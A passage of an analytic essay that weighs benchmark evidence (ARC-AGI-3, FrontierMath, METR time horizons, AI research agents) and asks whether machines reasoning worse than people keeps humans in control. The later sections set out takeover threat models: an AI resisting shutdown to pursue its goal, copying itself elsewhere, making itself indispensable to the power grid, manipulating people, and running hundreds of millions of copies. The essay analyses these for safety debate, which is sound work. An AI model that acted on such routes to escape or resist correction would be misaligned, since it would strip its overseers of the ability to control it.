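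Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he says was mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus, found that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models had wrongly been scored zero on unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also objected that the Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can write a very long answer without an error. If a model gets each fragment of text right with probability p, it gets T fragments in a row right with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 fragments, that is about 37% when p = 0.9999 and less than 0.005% when p = 0.999. He asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks and reports very high accuracy, though he says he ran too few trials for a reliable figure.

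The Apple researchers then revised their paper, dropping the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the collapse remained. Most models still failed River Crossing with three pairs, which does have a solution. In Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, they typically went wrong about 40 moves into the 255-move solution. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the models reached their output limits, and suggests that they cut their answers short to avoid writing too much. That may explain some unfinished answers, but not a wrong move near the beginning.

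The failures were real, but they are poor evidence of an inherent limit. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than matched models that answered without a long chain of steps, so a change in training had already raised the limit. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, few of whom could write out 1,023 moves without an error. They also barred the models from using programs, which makes sense in a study of how models think. But to judge how dangerous a system is, we need to know what it can do with the tools it will have, and a system that can write and run a short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi.

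### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 to measure how well a machine handles problems unlike any it has seen. In the first version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. Language models became far larger over those five years, so increasing their size alone was not enough to raise scores above that level.

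Scores rose quickly once developers built models that reason at length before answering. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that in March 2026 even the latest models still did poorly on the first version if they had to answer without this extra reasoning. Of all these results, this one looks most like a lasting limit on models that answer directly, and developers got past it by building models that reason first.

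ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the aim. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. They keep most of the games private and deliberately made those games different from the public examples. This is close to the sort of test Landgrebe and Smith predicted machines would fail.

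A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays. If a typical successful human player completes a level in h actions and the model needs a actions, the model scores

min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level, and nothing if it doesn't finish. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

At launch, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%. In the paper's April revision, which compares models with a more typical player instead of the second-best of ten, the best score is 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, six months after launch.

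OpenAI advertised a higher figure, 99.9%, which comes from running the same model with different software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, Astra's score on that same harness. The extra features alone can make a large difference, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)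 indicates.

The higher figure is still informative, because a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, while a model in the Standard harness has only its notes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with a good setup. With the Provider Adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, wrote on OpenAI's launch page that this was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

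ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the people who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players solved one of the public games, but only six of twelve solved another. If ARC Prize scored people as it scores models, someone who failed half the games, or wandered about before finishing them, would score far below 100%. On the second version of the test, a panel of people could solve every task between them, but the average individual scored 60%.

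People are still far cheaper. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

Developers may also train models on many similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that this probably happened, on purpose or not, with the first two versions of the benchmark. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual code for colours without being told what the numbers meant. Private games that differ from the public ones make such preparation less useful, but they can't rule it out. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

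### Mathematics at research level

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When the set launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems, or nearly 98%. It later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning too easy to tell leading models apart.

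The two scores come from different versions of the set, the original with 50 problems and the June 2026 version with 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that the update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. A correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so some of the early failures may have been the examiners' fault, as with Apple's impossible river crossings. But these errors cannot explain most of the rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

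Companies' own figures should also be read with some caution. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five of the scores in its launch post after publishing it. OpenAI lowered the FrontierMath score for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the set-up.

Mathematicians do more than solve problems that other people have chosen and that have known answers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. These might be evidence that AI can do more too, but until mathematicians have examined them, they are a company's claims about its own product. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI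 says that results without such proofs could contain errors.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the time horizons of AI agents using over a hundred software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes an expert two hours.

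Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR times people on the tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon works out at h / 4^(1/k), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k = 1 and a sixteenth if k = ½.

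*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all released within a single year. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, which hardly affects the trend. METR then gave a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated that month, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

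The warning is about the test, not the models. When a model completes nearly all the tasks in a collection, its 50% horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, is at or beyond the longest tasks, so METR has to infer it from very few results. METR (2026) examined how much its estimates depend on choices such as which tasks to include. Removing the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Correcting errors in the estimated human times might also lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

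The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is better evidence for those who think machines lack something. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. We would be surprised by a programmer who completed half of her five-hour jobs but was unreliable on jobs much longer than half an hour.

Part of this gap comes from the measurement. If METR records a task as taking one hour when it takes an expert five, a model that fails it will look unreliable at one-hour tasks, so such errors lower the measured 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is also rising. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that it had been doubling about every four months.

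### Research questions without a set answer

Nearly all these tests have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier to train models for similar tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research questions without such answers. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it expects. For each question, the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

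The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One of the agents had tried a few ways of detecting unusual data from the model's internal workings, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so the organisers would have rejected them unread.

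Some of the failures came from poor judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have been conclusive, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI programs that the agents asked to review their drafts raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but they needed to change their approach.

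The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except one software fault, which people had to repair. Of the eleven collaborators who gave Kirgis and colleagues a prediction on this point beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

This is the best recent evidence that machines still reason worse than people at something important, but it is limited. The test covered only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered both in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways, so the fault was probably not specific to one model. But both models are from about the same time, and one round of tests cannot show whether a limit will last. Kirgis and colleagues apply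 their conclusion only to today's agents and plan to repeat the work with newer ones.

Also, the experiment compared the agents with specialists who had spent months on these questions. Most people could not have written an acceptable paper on either question, even with six years instead of six days. The experiment shows that the agents' reasoning fell short of that of the best-qualified people, but not that it fell short of an ordinary adult's.

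### How people do on logic problems

People often reason badly too. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in the 1960s, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About one person in ten gets it right, and many choose A and 4.

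The logic is the same if the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. But this content is familiar, and most people see at once that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports experiments that tested people and language models on Wason's puzzle and two other kinds of logic problem. Both did better on the puzzle when it had a realistic setting. Both also tended to judge an argument by whether they believed its conclusion. This makes it easy to accept an argument such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers," whose conclusion is true but does not follow. On a simpler task, deciding whether one statement follows from another, both were fairly reliable and content mattered less.

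The models in these experiments are old, and current ones may make fewer such mistakes. The tested models may also have learned the errors from text that people wrote. Still, anyone who takes such errors as proof that machines don't really reason would have to say the same about people, who make them too.

These experiments also cast doubt on how the *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains the strengths and weaknesses of AI. According to the paper, models can automate work in fields that their training covered well and where something can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field. The description of models fits the evidence above rather well, since the agents that failed at open research had no exact check to guide them. But the description of people is too generous, since they find Wason's card problem harder than the bar problem, which has the same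 logic but a different subject.

### Uneven ability

Current systems have different strengths from humans. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra scored no higher at launch than the model it replaced on an overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It had improved at long professional tasks but become worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The same model had raised the like-for-like score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.2% to 62.7%. The leading models also change quickly, so any list of things that AI cannot do needs a date. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at the top of a later edition of the index.

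Because machines' abilities are so uneven, whether they reason better or worse than people depends on which tasks we count and which people we compare them with. An expert mathematician may be unable to solve most of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest set, but she is likely to know when to replace an idea that isn't working.

Tests cannot refute the claim that machines will never match human reasoning, since a limit might lie somewhere nobody has tested. But on the ARC-AGI tests and FrontierMath, models passed their apparent limits within a few years or even months, so the results don't support that claim. The claim that today's kind of model cannot match human reasoning holds up best for models that answer without working through intermediate steps, which still do poorly on the first ARC-AGI test. Leading systems no longer work that way, and nobody has shown where their limits lie.

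The claim that machines do *not yet* reason as well as people still holds if the task and the people are specified. As of mid-2026, AI agents could do the engineering for a piece of AI research, but they were much worse than specialists at deciding what to investigate, what would count as an answer, and when to start again.

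## The argument that the better reasoner stays in control

Tigers are stronger than people and horses are faster, yet people keep tigers in zoos and ride horses. The usual explanation is that people reason better. This suggests an argument for the inference from inferior reasoning to safety:

1. Humans control stronger and faster animals because humans reason better.
2. So whoever reasons better ends up in control.
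3. Humans reason better than machines (the premise).
4. So humans will stay in control of machines.

This human-dominance argument is the best one for inferring safety from poor reasoning, because it explains why the two should be linked. To take control, a machine would have to form a plan, hide it and foresee how people would respond, and a better reasoner should have the advantage at each stage. People also design the machines, decide what to connect them to, and can test a copy before using it, which are advantages they never had over tigers.

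### The gorilla problem

Step 2 also appears in the best-known argument that AI *is* dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humans owe their position to abilities that other animals' brains lack, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he defines it as whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines with substantially greater intelligence. Campanella (2024) starts the story about ten million years ago, when the ancestors of modern gorillas happened to give rise to the human line, whose bigger brains led to "effective world domination".

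Sceptics who use the human-dominance argument therefore agree with Bostrom and Russell about step 2 but disagree about step 3. If machines come to reason better than people, the sceptics' own argument implies that machines will be in control.

The argument for safety needs step 2 to be more reliable than Bostrom and Russell's argument does, though. They are warning of a risk, so they only need much better reasoners to take control often. Anyone who promises safety needs the worse reasoner to lose every time, or so nearly every time that the exceptions don't matter.

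The way people define intelligence can also make step 2 look stronger than it is. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls humans intelligent "to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve our objectives", and defines machine intelligence in the same way. On this definition, if two parties both want control, the one more likely to get it is to that extent more intelligent. Step 2 is then true almost by definition, but it can't help us predict who will win, because we would have to know who was likely to win before we could say who was more intelligent. To learn anything from step 2, we have to measure reasoning in some other way, such as with tests, and it is then an open question whether the party with the better scores ends up in control.

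Russell points out in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. Yet they survive only because people let them. Russell uses the example against those who say that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. It is also a reason not to rely on the things people still do better than machines. Human specialists may be better than AI agents at deciding what to investigate, but that skill protects us only if control depends on it.

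### Checkpoints

Landgrebe and Smith infer that AI is safe directly from the premise that machines can never have human-level intelligence. If ruling the world requires such intelligence, machines will never rule it. But this does not justify the "without Fear" in their subtitle, since people have good reason to fear many things that will never rule the world.

Other sceptics don't rely on the premise. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema*, argue that even if somebody built a superintelligent AI, people would still have many chances to stop it from wiping them out. They write that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that AI currently can't do any of these on its own.

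AI systems don't compete with us for resources, because people supply them with electricity, chips and networks. A system that killed people would destroy its own supplies, unless somebody had first automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and everything that connects them. It also couldn't kill large numbers of people directly without control of something like weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. Richards and colleagues call these developments checkpoints, because people would see them coming and could intervene. They admit that an AI might manipulate people into building or deploying things for it, and recommend training and software against manipulation, like those organisations already use against phishing.

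These four researchers reject step 2 of the human-dominance argument. They point out that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, over 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They also think that flawed, "not-so-intelligent" AI is more likely than superintelligent AI to kill millions of people by accident, for example if somebody built it into an automatic nuclear strike system. They are reassured about a takeover because AI depends on people, however well or badly it reasons.

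The psychologist Steven Pinker says of a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." He also trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to eliminate serious risks from AI. Russell replies that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that when it works, it does so because people point out how things might fail and then prevent those failures.

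In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the checkpoints argument step by step and find it unconvincing. They separate the checkpoints that come before anyone builds a superintelligence from those that come after. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for an AI pause in 2023.

They expect little from the later checkpoints. A superintelligence would by definition plan and persuade far better than people. It could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion with convincing fakes, and break into military networks. Before anyone tried to shut it down, it could copy itself to other computers or make itself so important to the power grid that a shutdown would cause chaos.

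Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build such a system, more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then everyone able to build it would have to agree not to. The danger is hard to recognise because new models have shown abilities that nobody predicted and researchers understand little of how models work inside. Companies also profit from continuing, which makes agreement difficult. No leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023, but that is only one case, and companies might respond differently to a danger they could see.

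The objections to the later checkpoints follow mostly from the definition of superintelligence, so they are much weaker if the premise is true. An AI that plans poorly will probably fail if it tries to hide copies of itself or make itself indispensable to the power grid. But the difficulties with the earlier checkpoint remain, because people can misjudge a machine, or disagree about it, however badly it reasons. People may also recognise a danger and go ahead anyway, as governments did when they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons knowing what they could do.

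### The off switch

The simplest checkpoint is switching the machine off. Turing said in 1951 that even if we could keep intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. In 2016, when an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, about AI causing human extinction, he replied by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues add that Schmidt has since described AI as an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

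Russell says that a superintelligent machine would foresee any attempt to switch it off and prevent it. The machine would do this even without a wish to live, because being switched off would stop it from achieving whatever goal people had given it. In his view, we can no more "just switch it off" than we can beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by just putting stones on the right squares. This comparison relies on AlphaGo being the better player, since a good player can beat a beginner that way. Russell's reply is therefore strong against those who expect to switch off a superintelligence, but much weaker against those who think no machine will ever reason as well as we do.

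Russell has also proposed a way to make machines more willing to accept correction, which is to leave them uncertain about what people want. He and three colleagues worked out the idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and others, 2017). Let U be the value of some action to the person in charge. A machine that acts at once can expect E[U], the average value of U given what the machine believes, and a machine that switches itself off gets 0. If it waits, and the person allows the action only when U is positive, it can expect

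E[max(U, 0)]

which is never less than either of the others. Suppose the machine believes that the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will stop the action if it is harmful.

This works only if the machine aims at what the person wants, the person judges correctly, and the machine is unsure what the action is worth. If the machine is certain that the action is worth 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so even a slight loss from delay is a reason not to wait. Poor reasoners are often certain when they shouldn't be, so a machine that reasons badly might be harder to correct than one that reasons well.

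### Wiener and Samuel

An off switch is no use to people who don't know they need it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made this point when computers were still rare. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it.

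Wiener did not claim that machines reasoned better than people. He thought the brain far superior in "the higher areas of logic", and expected that for a long time there would always be some level at which it was better. But machines were already faster and more precise at particular tasks, and people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished. Correction works only if

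time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Better reasoning may help people understand what a machine is doing sooner, but a fast machine leaves them less time to do so. Wiener wrote that by the time a driver sees the danger and stops the car, it may already have hit a wall.

Even when people have time to intervene, they may not know that they should. Wiener compared the people in charge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because his muscles work but send no information about their position. He also described an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's gravest example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from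 what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, replied in the same journal four months later. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, reports Samuel's view at greater length. He expected that machines would one day modify their own rules and even design better machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would require people to understand still more themselves. He thought that humans, as the originators,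 would necessarily stay on top.

Samuel was right that machines don't work by magic, but Wiener was worried about machines that carry out their instructions, and had not said that they have a will. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener retells, the broom obeys perfectly and nearly drowns the boy. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions is even compatible with Russell's later argument, in which a machine avoids being switched off so that it can achieve the goal it was given. Samuel also told *Fortune* that his program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant this as reassurance, but it is close to what Wiener had warned about.

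Samuel's claim that people must understand how to do something before a machine can do it has aged worse than the rest of his reply, because trained neural networks contradict it. But Samuel still disagreed with Wiener some twenty years later, when he wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

### Reasoning or culture

The human-dominance argument begins with the claim that people control other animals because they reason better. This is partly true, since no chimpanzee could design a cage. But human brains have changed little in the last 100,000 years, and for most of that time people lived in small bands with simple tools. They learned to farm, build cities and transform continents only in about the last 10,000 years. Reasoning ability that stayed much the same cannot by itself explain that change.

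The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans' main advantage is culture, the skills and knowledge that people learn from each other and improve over generations. He discusses the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local people lived partly on nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless it is prepared properly. The explorers ate it without knowing the full method and wasted away. They presumably reasoned as well as anyone else, but they lacked knowledge that the local people had built up over many generations.

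Experiments on apes and children also support this view. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but did much better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching somebody else. Adults would have beaten the chimpanzees at everything, but they have had years to learn from other people.

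If Henrich is right, a machine that reasons worse than a person might still gain a good deal of power by drawing on shared knowledge and cooperating with others. Language models start with a large part of human culture because they learn from human writing. His view also weakens the gorilla problem, because a brilliant machine with no supplies, allies or equipment would be rather like the lost explorers. Russell's claim that everything civilisation offers is "the product of our intelligence" is true of billions of people working over thousands of years, but it does not follow that one very intelligent machine could overpower them all.

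Wiener's own example of a clever subordinate also counts against step 2. He imagines a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and says the philosopher must often have dominated his master's actions. Even if he did, he remained a slave, because the law and the soldiers were on the master's side.

### Strength in numbers

Machines might also make up in numbers for what they lack as individuals. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity without being any cleverer than people. It takes far more computing to train a large model than to run it. If training takes C operations, and one copy needs r operations a second, the same computers could afterwards run

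C / (r × 31.5 million)

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. If C is 10³⁰ and r is 10¹⁴, that is about 300 million copies. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, many times the number of people in any army. The copies would have no bodies, but he suggests that they could make money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely.

The calculation is uncertain because nobody knows how much computing a human-level system would need. To threaten human control, the copies would also have to share an aim that conflicts with ours and find enough computers that people could not easily disconnect. But several hundred million copies working without sleep would be a formidable opponent even if each reasoned no better than an office clerk.

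Karnofsky assumes systems of roughly human ability, so his argument works best against those who think machines will fall only slightly short of us. Having many machines helps less if the shortfall is large. Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots, so if one overlooks a flaw in a plan, the rest may well overlook it too. A million copies can do a million times as much work, and could make many more attempts, but they may not have much better judgement than one. Arguments for human dominance that compare one machine with one person leave out the number of machines, and their defenders have to explain why better reasoning would still keep humans in control when there are many machines.

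### Giving control away

People might also lose control without any AI outwitting them or wanting power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, companies and governments have less reason to look after people's interests. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens' consent less, as is already true of some governments funded by oil. Citizens who matter less economically then have less political influence to reverse the change.

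Writers in the 1960s had similar fears. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, quotes the microbiologist René Dubos, who said that technology could not escape human control in theory but was following "an essentially independent course" in practice. Burck describes a fear that computers would tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves, because machines give such "neat, clean" answers. He notes that this fear makes sense only while machines remain inferior, since machines with better judgement than people would make better decisions. David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler gave the example of a computer that plans a highway's route from physical measurements and ignores the ugliness the road will create. They also worried that military systems would react so quickly that the people officially in charge would have no time to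 decide anything.

Burck thought that competition would prevent the worst of this, because a company that left its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect the opposite, because a company that insists on human decisions will lose to rivals that use faster and cheaper AI. Burck's argument works if machines make bad decisions and the company bears the losses. But a worse decision may still be more profitable if it costs a hundredth as much to make, or if other people suffer the consequences, such as those who live beside the ugly highway.

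It is hard to say how far this could go. If machines always reasoned much worse than people, companies and governments would still need people for a good deal of their work. The full disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore seems to require machines that can replace people at most of the valuable work, though they need not be better than people at all of it.

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that simple systems already have great influence. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media "aren't particularly intelligent", he writes, but they reach billions of people. He claims that they learn to change users' preferences, making people more extreme and therefore more predictable, and he partly blames them for a resurgence of fascism. The evidence for such large effects is mixed at best. In a 2023 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithm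 with a chronological feed for some Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election, and found no significant change in polarisation. Still, these systems didn't have to outwit anyone to gain their reach, because companies found them profitable.

### Where superior reasoning protects us

The inference is most convincing for deliberate takeover by a single system, especially if people are watching it. Such a system would have to deceive people who are better at detecting deception than it is at deceiving, and make plans that survive their countermeasures. If it reasons much worse than they do, it will probably fail. Even here, the protection depends on how well people actually reason at the time. The machine has to get past whoever is on duty, and a tired operator on a night shift may miss something that a team of experts would have noticed at once.

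Humans' superior reasoning helps much less if a machine acts before anyone can understand what it is doing, or if people give it more control one decision at a time, with a good reason each time. It also does little against large numbers of systems that are almost as capable as humans. Staying in control then depends more on how quickly people find out that something is wrong, who has the authority to stop the machines, and whether people can still do without them.

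## Viruses and asteroids

The human-dominance argument is about contests for control, but many things that kill people aren't competing with them for anything. Taken as a general rule, the argument implies that nothing that reasons worse than people can seriously endanger them. That rule is false, because a virus or an asteroid can kill millions of people and neither reasons at all.

### How a virus does harm

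A virus is a set of genetic instructions in a coat of protein. It cannot reproduce by itself, but if it gets into a suitable living cell, the cell follows the instructions and makes many copies. The virus that causes COVID-19 gets in because a protein on its surface fits a protein on cells in the human airways. If every infected person infects R others, one case leads to Rⁿ new cases in the nth round. With R = 2, that is about a thousand new cases in the tenth round and a million in the twentieth.

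Copying also produces errors. Most make no difference or damage the virus, but a few help it spread, and the versions that carry them become more common. A virus can come to evade people's immunity this way without aiming to. Someone who judges reasoning by its results might call this process a kind of reasoning. It would be very poor reasoning, since it works by blind trial and error and can't plan ahead. The virus would still be a counterexample, because it would reason far worse than we do and kill us anyway.

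According to the World Health Organization's annual report *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), 22.1 million more people died from 2020 to 2023 than expected from earlier trends. This figure includes people killed directly by the virus and people who died because the pandemic disrupted their health care. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths. The larger number is uncertain because many countries lack good death records. WHO's earlier estimate for 2020 and 2021 alone, in PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), had a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. But even the reported deaths alone make the virus a serious danger.

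Smallpox was far worse, killing some 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to UN News' *Lessons from 40 year ‘victory over smallpox’*.

### How an asteroid does harm

An asteroid does harm through its energy of motion,

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A rock 10 kilometres across has a mass of about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. At 20 kilometres a second, its energy is about 3 × 10²³ joules, or 75 million megatons of TNT, which is more than a million times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

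An asteroid of roughly that size struck Chicxulub, in what is now Mexico, 66 million years ago. It left a crater about 180 kilometres wide and threw up dust, soot and sulphur that blocked sunlight. Plants stopped growing, and the animals that depended on them starved. About three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds.

No asteroid is known to have killed large numbers of people, so the evidence for this counterexample comes from physics and fossils. Smaller asteroids are far more common, but at the same speed, one a tenth as wide carries a thousandth of the energy. In 2013 a rock about 20 metres across, which nobody had detected beforehand, exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass.

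### What people have done about them

One can reply that people defeated smallpox by reasoning. WHO's *Statue commemorates smallpox eradication* (2010) gives a short history. In 1796 the English physician Edward Jenner found that infecting someone with cowpox, a related disease, protected them against smallpox. The vaccine spoiled quickly in tropical heat until Leslie Collier developed a dried version in the 1950s that health workers could carry in their bags for 30 days. A new two-pointed needle then let them use a quarter as much vaccine. In 1967, when WHO began its intensified campaign, smallpox still killed 2 million people.

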